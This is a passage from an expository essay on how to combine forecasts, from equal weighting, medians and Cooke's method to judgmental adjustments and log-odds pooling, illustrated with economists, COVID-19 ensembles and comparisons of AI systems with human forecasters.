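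Part of the puzzle may be that competitions are too small to show a difference. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) simulated a pair of forecasts whose best weights were 0.25 and 0.75, then ran a standard statistical test for whether the estimated weights beat equal weights. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the difference less than half the time. The paper proposes estimating the weights and the forecasting models' parameters in a single step. This may help someone who builds all the models, but it can't be done with forecasts from human experts.

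*The Simulacrum* (2026) proposes training a neural network to recover combination weights from artificial series, each a blend of an exponential smoothing series and an ARIMA series in known proportions. This requires realistic simulations of the forecasts being combined, which are easier to write for two statistical models than for a panel of AI experts.

### Tests on professional economists

Surveys of professional economic forecasters are useful for testing weights because the same people forecast the same quantities for years. Elliott and Liao used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly forecasts since 1968. They formed all 6,648 possible groups of three forecasters who had predicted economic growth in more than 40 of the same quarters. For each group, they compared equal weights with estimated optimal weights on outcomes not used for the estimation.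 Equal weights gave more accurate forecasts in about half the groups.

The survey also shows why there is so little to gain. Any two forecasters tended to make errors of similar size, and every pair's errors were positively correlated, in most cases strongly.

In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested many ways of combining forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey, including weights based on past performance, estimated optimal weights, and trimmed means, which drop the most extreme forecasts. Few beat the simple average for economic growth or unemployment, though more did for inflation. Genre and colleagues then corrected for the number of schemes they had tested, since the best of many will look good partly by luck. If twenty useless schemes each had an independent 5% chance of appearing to win, at least one would do so 64% of the time. After this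 correction, they cautioned against assuming that the improvements would last.

*Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, a 2012 discussion paper on forecasts of euro-area growth and inflation, reports that estimated weights work well even with many forecasters if the weights are all positive and add up to one. These constraints prevent the extreme weights that the unrestricted formula produces when forecasters' errors are highly correlated.

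Even real differences in skill may not be stable enough to use for weighting forecasts. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found systematic differences in accuracy among the European forecasters, but the differences changed with how hard the period was to forecast. Weights calculated in a quiet period could therefore favor the wrong forecasters in a crisis.

### Trained and untrained ensembles in the COVID-19 pandemic

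The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub ran one of the most thorough live tests of weighting forecasts. From April 2020, academic, government and industry teams sent it weekly forecasts of deaths in each state, and later of cases, one to four weeks ahead. The Hub combined them into a single forecast, or ensemble, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications.

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of ensemble in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. The untrained ensembles counted every team equally, taking either the mean or the median of their forecasts. The trained ensembles used the ten teams with the best scores over the previous twelve weeks and gave more weight to the better ones.

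The trained ensembles did better than the untrained ones for both cases and deaths up to the end of April 2021, while the researchers were still developing their methods. The researchers then stopped changing their methods and scored new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. In that period, the trained ensembles still did better for deaths but did worse for cases.

Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so a good model could predict changes in deaths from earlier changes in cases. A few teams did this consistently well. The trained ensemble gave their forecasts large weights and beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week.

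Cases had no such early signal, and teams moved quickly between the top and bottom of the rankings. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid rise of the Delta wave, and it scored best by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave declined, and a few weeks later it scored worst. Much the same happened to another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022. In each wave, the trained ensemble gave the successful model more weight just as that model started to fail.

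Ray and colleagues also calculated, with hindsight, the best weights for each week. These were only weakly related from one week to the next, so a more elaborate way of estimating weights from past scores would probably not have solved the problem. The trained ensembles also had ample data, with over 600 results from twelve weeks in more than fifty states and territories, though results from neighbouring places and weeks are far from independent.

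In November 2021 the Hub switched to a trained ensemble only for its death forecasts. Two months later it limited the weight any one team could receive.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Forecasts with equal weights can still be averaged in several ways. The mean uses the size of every forecast, so one absurd number can move it a long way. The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are. A trimmed mean drops a set share of forecasts from each end and averages the rest, while a winsorized mean replaces those forecasts with the nearest remaining value before averaging. For forecasts of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 95, the mean is 57 and the median is 50. The trimmed and winsorized means are also 50 if one forecast at each end is dropped or replaced.

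The debate over whether to use the mean or the median is older than forecasting competitions. In 1906 Francis Galton examined 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a livestock show. The median guess was within nine pounds of the truth, and he recommended using the median. Wang and colleagues find that later studies disagree, with some favouring the mean, others the median, and one finding no significant difference. Trimmed and winsorized means seem most useful when forecasts vary a great deal.

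In ordinary conditions, the mean and median of a set of forecasts can perform almost equally well. *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes an M4 entry that took the median of four statistical forecasts and came sixth. The mean of the same four would have had a percentage error only 0.3% higher. On hourly series, however, one of the four methods had more than twice the error of the combination, and the mean did 16% worse than the median.

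The COVID-19 Hub's forecasts showed the same pattern on a larger scale. In most weeks, the mean and the median scored about equally, but occasionally the mean failed badly. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's reported deaths included a large temporary spike, and some teams extrapolated it to enormous numbers. The Hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020.

The median also ignores an extreme forecast that turns out to be right. The Hub's median forecasts tended to be lower than its mean forecasts, and for cases they were too low more often than the mean forecasts were. Median forecasts of AI progress could also be too low if a few forecasters correctly expect very fast progress. The median protects better against mistakes such as a misread question or a misplaced decimal. With a small pool, someone can instead check each extreme forecast for such mistakes and then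 use the mean.

### When unequal weights win

Unequal weights help when forecasters differ a lot in accuracy. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, if the second forecaster's errors are 50% larger than the first's, equal weights give a variance of 1.19. This is worse than using the better forecaster alone and 23% worse than the best combination, so fewer than ten past outcomes are enough for estimated weights to beat equal ones. At this correlation, a simple average is worse than the better forecaster alone once the other's errors are more than about 30% larger. The simple average is a good choice when forecasters are roughly equal in accuracy, but someone has to check that they are.

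Long track records, like large gaps in skill between forecasters, make unequal weighting more useful, provided that skill persists. The Good Judgment Project had many forecasters and several years of questions, and it gave more weight to people with better records.

A simpler option is to choose a small group and average its forecasts with equal weights. In 2014 Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick tested this on 90 sets of human judgments and economic forecasts, and found that the average of the five people with the best past records was accurate across a wide range of conditions. By the error formula, if errors have a correlation of 0.5, five people whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 have an expected squared error of 0.6. A crowd of 100 whose errors are 20% larger has an expected squared error of 0.73. At that correlation, the five are more accurate than the crowd as long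 as their errors are more than about 8% smaller. But if the five think alike and the correlation among them is 0.7, their expected squared error rises to 0.76 and the crowd is more accurate. It is therefore safer to check that forecasters chosen for their records don't all rely on the same argument.

Averaging a small group of forecasts also helps when the pool contains near copies. Elliott and Liao simulated eight forecasters, six of whom made almost identical forecasts, with 100 past outcomes for choosing a method. The unpredictable part of the outcome had a variance of 1. The average of all eight had a squared error of 1.74, compared with 1.61 for estimated optimal weights and 1.53 for an average of the subset that had done best in the past. In another simulation, with no near copies and with seven of the eight making unrelated errors, the average of all eight did best at 1.16, followed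 by the best past subset at 1.21 and the estimated weights at 1.23. Choosing a subset introduces estimation error of its own, and the benefit outweighs that error only if much of the pool is redundant. A pool of AI forecasts with six trend lines fitted to one data series is redundant in this way, which is clear without any record of past accuracy. Averaging the six first and counting the result as one forecast solves the problem.

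### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts who have no forecasting record. Analysts use it to estimate risks such as a dam failing or a volcano erupting, where they may have only a few experts and no data on the event itself. The method has the following steps.

1. The analysts write a set of test questions, often ten or more, from the experts' own field. They know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not.
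2. For each test question and each real question, every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.
3. The analysts score each expert's calibration. About 5% of the true answers should fall below the expert's lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest value. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern at least as much by chance.
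4. They also score how informative each expert is, which means how narrow the ranges are compared with a broad reference distribution.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight at all.

The weights depend mostly on calibration. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges on ten questions and four of the answers fall outside them. A well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1.3% of the time, so this expert gets little or no weight. An expert with extremely wide ranges would pass the calibration test but get a low score for information.

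About ten questions can be enough for this method because it only has to detect large faults, such as the much too narrow ranges that many experts give. Estimating optimal weights takes far more questions because it requires measuring small differences in accuracy and the correlations between errors.

A fair test of the weights uses questions that did not help to set them. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke ran this test on 33 studies, setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of the 33, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, so someone who mainly fears being overconfident may still prefer them.

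Cooke's method is harder to apply to AI. The test questions should resemble the real ones, but experts already know most of the past results that matter, such as how fast scores rose on a well-known benchmark. Analysts could ask about unpublished measurements or about results due within a few weeks. A good score on those would show that an expert can judge their own uncertainty about the near future, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can do so for 2035.

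### How many resolved questions would AI forecasts need?

Elliott and Liao's rule gives a rough estimate of how long a track record is needed before weighting AI forecasts by past accuracy. Estimated weights are as accurate as equal weights when (m − 1)/T equals the extra squared error from equal weighting, as a fraction of the smallest possible error. In their simulations, that extra error was below 5% in most cases. The table shows how many independent resolved questions are needed for the two methods to be equally accurate if the extra error is 5% or 2%.

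| Forecasts in the pool | Equal weights cost 5% | Equal weights cost 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 |
| 7 | 120 | 300 |
| 10 | 180 | 450 |

With these numbers of questions, a weighted average only matches an equal-weighted one. Keeping half of the possible gain from weighting takes twice as many questions. The rule also assumes that all the questions are on a comparable scale, so errors in benchmark points and errors in billions of dollars of revenue need converting to a common scale first.

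The true requirement is much larger, because AI questions from the same year largely test the same guess. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence any two such questions give about who is more accurate has a correlation of 0.3. Then n questions provide as much evidence as n / [1 + 0.3(n − 1)] independent ones. Ten questions are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones and forty to 3.1, and adding more questions from the same year can never raise the total above about 3.3.

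On that assumption, someone combining three sources, such as an expert panel, a trend line and a detailed model, would need about 13 years at forty questions a year to reach the 40 in the table. If equal weights were only 2% worse, it would take more than 30 years. The sources would change in that time, because panels replace members and modellers rewrite their models. Short-term questions resolve faster, but the COVID-19 results suggest that skill at forecasting four weeks ahead can disappear when conditions change, and most decisions about AI depend on forecasts several years ahead.

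For now, the sensible starting point for combining forecasts of AI progress is to merge near copies and then weight the forecasts equally. Even a short track record can justify leaving out a source if its errors are much larger than the others' or its ranges miss the truth far more often than they should. But nobody knows enough to justify weights that differ by only a few percentage points. Weighting also cannot remove an error that every forecast shares. If each forecast is too low by b on average, any weighted average of them will be too low by b as well.

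## Does judgment improve on a statistical forecast?

A person who knows something the data do not contain can sometimes correct an error that every forecast in a pool shares. For example, a sales manager who has just heard that a rival's factory burned down can beat any formula fitted to past sales. But she may also raise a forecast because she is hopeful, or lower it because last month went badly. Researchers have found many adjustments of both kinds. AI systems can now make judgmental forecasts too, by reading the news about a question and giving a probability, and in 2026 the best of them roughly matched the best human forecasters.

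### Inside knowledge in the M2 competition

Critics of M1 objected that real forecasters know more than past values, so Makridakis and his colleagues designed M2 to address this. Their paper, *The M2-competition* (1993), gives examples of what someone inside a company might know: a machine has broken down, a major competitor faces a strike, or a price is about to rise steeply.

According to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M2 competition*, the organisers used only 29 series, 23 from four companies and six macroeconomic. Forecasters could mix statistical methods with their own judgment and ask the companies for more information. They worked in real time over three rounds, receiving fresh data before each new round and an analysis of the forecasts so far before the last.

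This help gave the forecasters almost no advantage. *The M2-competition* found few or no differences in accuracy between their forecasts and those in M1 or in Makridakis and Hibon's 1979 study.

But M2's design may have limited how much judgment could help. To protect the companies' secrets, the organisers multiplied each company's figures by a constant. A forecaster could still use a rule such as "a 10% price rise cuts sales by about 5%", but not the news that a customer had ordered 500 extra units, because she did not know how much 500 units was on the disguised scale. Makridakis and colleagues later wrote that it was not clear whether the participants had a fair chance to improve their forecasts by judgment. M2 also had only 29 series, which may have been too few to detect a modest gain from judgment.

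### Adjustments at four companies

Supply-chain companies usually forecast demand by computer, and a planner then adjusts the forecast, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances. This gives researchers two forecasts of the same quantity, one with judgment and one without. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared the two using more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies.

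The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to bring bigger gains, while small ones often made the forecast worse. A planner who cuts a forecast by 40% probably has a reason, such as a lost contract, whereas one who moves it by 2% is more likely to be reacting to random variation in recent sales.

Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and planners more often made them in the wrong direction, raising a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and colleagues attributed this to a general bias towards optimism. In an earlier article on the same companies, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) asked business forecasters whether accuracy would suffer if they made half as many adjustments.

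The finding about size probably applies to AI forecasts, since small adjustments add noise in any field, but the finding about direction may not. Sales planners have reasons to hope for high sales, whereas most past forecasts of AI progress have been too low. People who work at AI companies are more like the planners, because they know things that outsiders do not and have reasons to be hopeful about their own products.

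### Half model, half manager

A forecaster can accept half of every adjustment instead of deciding which ones to trust. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch tested this in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager* (1990). In all five business forecasting tasks they studied, a combination of model and manager did better than either alone. On average, the combination explained 16% more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, an increase of 0.09 in the share explained. They recommended equal weights as a rule of thumb.

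A little algebra shows when half is a good choice. Suppose the manager's adjustment is v + n, where v reflects real information and n is noise unrelated to it. If the company applies a fraction k of the adjustment, it misses (1 − k)v of the information and lets in kn of the noise. The expected squared error from these two sources is

(1 − k)²V + k²N,

where V and N are the average squares of v and n. The best fraction is V / (V + N), so half is exactly right when the information and the noise are equally large. With V = N = 1, the error is 1 if the company ignores the manager, 1 if it accepts the whole adjustment and 0.5 if it accepts half.

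Accepting half of a manager's adjustment also works well when the best fraction is somewhat higher or lower. The error rises equally fast on both sides of the best fraction, so accepting half beats ignoring the adjustment whenever the best fraction is above a quarter, and beats accepting all of it whenever the best fraction is below three quarters. The best fraction falls outside that range only when the manager's adjustments contain almost no information or almost no noise. The small adjustments at the four companies look like the first case, and for them the best fraction is close to zero.

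Judgment can also improve a forecast when the forecasters have no inside knowledge. In *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, a laboratory study from 1986, two groups each used two judgmental methods to forecast 68 monthly series from M1. Combining these forecasts with each other or with simple exponential smoothing gave more accurate results than the single forecasts. The forecasters saw the same numbers that went into the formula, so the gain must have come from errors that partly cancelled.

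### Experts and trend lines on the cost of energy

The closest parallel to forecasting AI is forecasting energy technology. The costs of solar panels and wind turbines changed quickly, policy affected them, and experts had strong opinions about where they were heading. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way, Verdolini and Diaz Anadon, PNAS, 2021) tested those opinions.

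Meng and colleagues collected forecasts of technology costs that experts had made in earlier years, each with a range of uncertainty. They then worked out what simple models would have forecast from the data available at various past dates. Some of the models used Moore's law, under which cost changes by a constant percentage each year. Others used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the fall is 20% per doubling, three doublings bring the cost down to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51% of where it started. For six technologies, Meng and colleagues could compare the experts' and the models' forecasts with the actual costs in 2019.

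The models did better than the experts overall. But every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies, so the experts and models mostly erred in the same direction. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and social and market forces had changed the whole sector in ways that the experts did not fully anticipate and the past data did not fully reflect. In the paper's forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', even though the experts had done worse.

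Averaging the model's forecast equally with the experts' would not have solved this problem, because when two forecasts err in the same direction, their average is worse than the better one. The equal mixture worked for Blattberg and Hoch because their managers had information the models lacked, and the two made different errors. Expert panels on technology seem to err in the same direction as the trend, but by more. The XPT fits this pattern, since trend extrapolation did better than most individual forecasters on the questions that have resolved.

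The energy study is a limited guide. Its six technologies shared the same decade and climate policies, so they amount to far fewer than six independent tests. The experts also gave their forecasts in surveys, with no prize for accuracy.

### Language models against the best human forecasters

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can answer almost any forecasting question in minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, scores them on questions whose answers are not yet known. Software generates its "dataset" questions from templates, using records such as share prices and economic statistics. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and are more often about one-off events.

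In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then studies their reasoning and produces the final forecast. On market questions, Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

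In the autumn, the best specialised AI forecasters were still almost level with superforecasters on ForecastBench's index, where perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI forecasters, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for general-purpose models without special tuning. The top two figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097, and the ordinary person's to about 0.138.

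Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. ForecastBench adjusts statistically for the difficulty of each question set, but the institute warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions suit machines because they depend on looking up data, and that the benchmark tests so many systems that one may eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about the 2024 baseline is sound, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

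Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used that price as a baseline and compared forecasters against it. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it by more than luck could explain across so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On this evidence, the best human judgment and the best machine judgment are level partly because neither improves much on a good market price.

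The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and machines on the same questions at the same time. The human team is ten "Pro" forecasters chosen for their records on the platform. The bot team is the ten AI forecasters that did best on a separate set of questions, so a bot cannot make the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison. Metaculus reports that the teams shared 99 questions in spring 2026. The Pros had three days to forecast each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

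For a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the Pros' probability. A negative score means the bots did worse. The last column of the table converts each season's average score into the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened, if the Pros had given it 70%.

| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | Bots' probability where Pros gave 70% |
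|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December, reports the latest comparison. The Pros' lead over the bots was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually, down from nine of ten in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with one of the companies that build such systems, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete with the best people.

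Top human forecasters and top AI systems are now about equally accurate on questions that resolve within a few months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. He also argues that researchers still have to learn how well this success carries over to less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Forecasts of AI capabilities in 2030 also differ from the questions in forecasting tournaments, and neither humans nor AI systems have a track record on them.

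### Do different models make the same errors?

A forecaster can easily collect predictions from many AI systems, but their errors are not independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from different companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for members of a human crowd.

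The error formula for averages shows that combining three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces expected squared error by only about 15% compared with using one of them, while a correlation of 0.2 gives a 53% reduction. But 0.77 overstates how alike the models are, because each error is the probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. A forecaster who always answers 60% and one who always answers 40% have perfectly correlated errors, even though they disagree on every question. The human figures come from different questions, so they may not be comparable.

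All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, so their mean would have been about 11 points too high. This finding does not depend on the correlation. The best of the three had a Brier score of 0.161, compared with 0.084 for the platform's human community. These were older models without web search. Some had probably seen the answers to a few questions in training, although Spiro found much the same correlation after removing the suspicious cases.

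Newer models show the same tendency to cluster. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) measures how far apart five models' probabilities were on 113 questions when all five had the same research. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Grok 4 and a model that the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more.

Aitchison and colleagues then tried every permitted way of drawing five forecasts from the five models. The best combination took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but replacing it with the best alternative lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each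 could substitute for the other. Since they chose the best combination on the same 113 questions they used to score it, that exact mixture is unlikely to stay best, but the general point agrees with the formula.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used ForecastBench forecasts to compare 70 AI forecasters in 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In 11 of the groups, a weighted mixture of two weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. Some of these results may be luck, since each group had about 70 possible pairs on average, but in all 16 groups at least one pair came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score. Adding more models did not consistently help.

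Metaculus found the same limit. In spring 2026, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pros on its own, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The weaker bots' errors evidently did not cancel out, so a pool of AI forecasts should contain a few good and dissimilar models.

Averaging several answers from one model also helps a little, since its answers vary from run to run. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.118 for one run of its forecasting system and 0.114 for the average of ten runs, with little further gain beyond about ten. Averaging does not remove the model's bias.

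### Does it help to mix human and machine forecasts?

After ACE, IARPA tested this directly in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition. One competing team built SAGE, a system that showed people the forecasts of statistical models and then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on 1,085 people who forecast 398 real-world questions over eight months. SAGE was more accurate than a comparison group of people without machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine forecasts did better than those who saw only historical data, and adding the machine forecasts to the combined forecast improved it further.

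Those machine forecasts came from models of past data, so human judgment could usefully complement them, but a language model reads the same news as a human forecaster and might add less. *AIA Forecaster* tested this by mixing an AI system's forecasts with market prices, which summarise the opinions of traders. On busy markets, the prices had a Brier score of 0.111 and the AI system 0.126. A mixture with about two thirds of its weight on the price scored 0.106, better than either. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI system scored 0.075, the price 0.097 and the mixture 0.079, slightly worse than the AI system alone. Adding the weaker forecast helped only on the busy markets, where the two were closer in accuracy.

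According to *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), the best AI model in a tournament on new business ventures, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than every combination the researchers tried, including a mixture of itself and the best human expert. Individual skill varied widely, and simple averages do badly in such cases.

People can also use an AI system as an assistant while they forecast, instead of averaging their forecasts with its forecasts afterwards. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when the researchers instructed the assistant to be overconfident. This suggests that part of the benefit may come from thinking harder about the question, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

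If human forecasters rely on the same few models, their forecasts will also become more alike, and combining them with AI forecasts will improve accuracy less. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts had moved towards the models' later answers, but no more than could be explained by their movement towards the true answer. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and it covered only the first months after the launch.

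### When to adjust a trend

The evidence on people and machines supports starting from a statistical forecast and changing it only for specific information that the data do not contain. M2's forecasters had little such information they could use, and they gained little from judgment. The planners at the four companies did best when they made large changes, which more often had a definite reason.

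Experiments with the *AIA Forecaster* system give some support to the idea that further thought improves a forecast only when it comes with new information. Another model reviewed ten forecasts of each question, whose plain average had a Brier score of 0.114. The reviewer did worse than the average when it picked the forecast it thought best (0.119) and when it wrote its own after reading the ten (0.117). It did better, at 0.1125, only when it searched for facts that would settle the disagreements and replaced the average only if it was highly confident in the change. These differences are small. In a live test on 64 markets, the system scored 0.100 with web search and 0.361 without it. The score without search was worse than answering 50% every time.

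The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 shows how the rule would work for AI. These models learn, through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released an early version of the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024. It reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

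A trend line fitted to mathematics scores up to that August included no data on reasoning models. The people who built o1 knew about the jump first. Outsiders had a hint in July, when Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry, but the report gave them little basis for estimating the size of the effect. A forecaster could reasonably have widened the range upwards in July and raised the central forecast too in September. The September results came from mathematics, coding and science, so they justified a large change on benchmarks in those subjects and a smaller one elsewhere. Three months later, o3's result on FrontierMath showed that revising upwards had been right.

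A general belief that AI companies will keep finding new methods would not have justified the same adjustment. Earlier discoveries helped produce the past rise in scores, so extending the trend already accounts for new discoveries at about the old rate. Raising the forecast to allow for them would count them twice. The forecaster needs a reason to think that a particular discovery is bigger than usual, or that it is too recent to have affected the scores.

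It is harder to decide how much to adjust a forecast for AI than for sales, because a sales planner can look up what the last ten promotions did, while an AI forecaster has only a handful of comparable breakthroughs. Based on the algebra of the half-and-half rule, a forecaster can start by estimating the full effect from whatever early measurements exist and applying about half of it, unless there is good reason to think the estimate is mostly information or mostly noise. If the trend had put a benchmark score at 40% in a year's time and o1's results had suggested 60%, the adjusted forecast would be 50%.

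It also helps to record the trend forecast, the adjustment and the reason for it separately, as the four companies' records in effect did, so that the forecaster can score the adjustment by itself once the outcome is known. Adjustments also become outdated. By the middle of 2025, most benchmark records included a run of reasoning models, so a trend line fitted to the latest scores already reflected much of their effect, and adding the old adjustment on top would have counted that effect again.

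## How should several probabilities be turned into one?

Many forecasts are probabilities, which are harder to average than sales figures or benchmark scores. They must lie between 0 and 1, and a rise of one percentage point doubles a 1% chance but barely changes a 50% chance. The common pooling rules give nearly the same result for moderate probabilities but can differ by a factor of six for unlikely events.

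### Four pooling rules

The mean and the median work for probabilities as they do for other forecasts. Researchers also call the mean of several probabilities the linear pool.

The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1/9, or 0.111. It then multiplies the odds of all N forecasters, takes the Nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

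O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_N)^(1/N), pooled probability = O / (1 + O).

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so many papers call this rule the mean of log odds.

Extremizing is an extra step that pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1:

extremized probability = O^d / (1 + O^d).

With d = 1.5, a pooled probability of 70% becomes 78% and 90% becomes 96%, while 50% stays at 50% because its odds are 1.

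Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%. Their odds are 0.0101, 0.111 and 1.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1% + 10% + 50%) / 3 | 20.3% |
| Median | middle value | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | cube root of 0.0101 × 0.111 × 1 = 0.104 | 9.4% |
| The same, extremized with d = 1.5 | 0.104^1.5 = 0.0335 | 3.2% |

The rules differ in how much one extreme forecast changes the result. If the most sceptical forecaster had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would still be about 20% and the median 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 2.2%. That lower figure is an improvement if she knows something the others don't, but a serious error if she misplaced a decimal point. Under the geometric mean of odds, a single forecast of exactly 0% also makes the pooled probability 0 regardless of the other forecasts, so researchers usually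 change such answers to something like 0.1% before pooling.

The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose all three forecasters learn of something that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not. Each should triple her odds, which gives 2.9%, 25% and 75%. Pooling these by the geometric mean of odds gives 23.8%, and so does tripling the odds of the old pooled forecast. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 34.3% if the forecasters update first and 43.4% if they pool first.

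The choice of rule hardly matters for moderate probabilities. For example, forecasts of 40%, 55% and 70% have a mean of 55.0%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 55.3%.

### How the Good Judgment Project won ACE

To win ACE, the Good Judgment Project combined the forecasts of thousands of volunteers. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes the method in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019). The project's algorithm gave more weight to people who had better records and to people who updated their forecasts more often. It then extremized the result by an amount that depended on how diverse and sophisticated the forecasters were. Weighting by past record made sense because the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65.

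Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, set out a version of these steps that they tested on the project's data. It keeps only the most recent forecasts on each question, because older ones miss the latest news. Each remaining forecaster gets a weight proportional to

(accuracy)^a × (updating)^b.

Accuracy is 1 minus the forecaster's average Brier score on other questions, and updating is how often she revised her forecast, compared with the most active forecaster. The exponents a and b are chosen using past results. If a were 4, a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.10 would get about twice the weight of someone who always answered 50% and updated equally often. The last step moves the weighted average, usually away from 50%, by an amount also based on past results.

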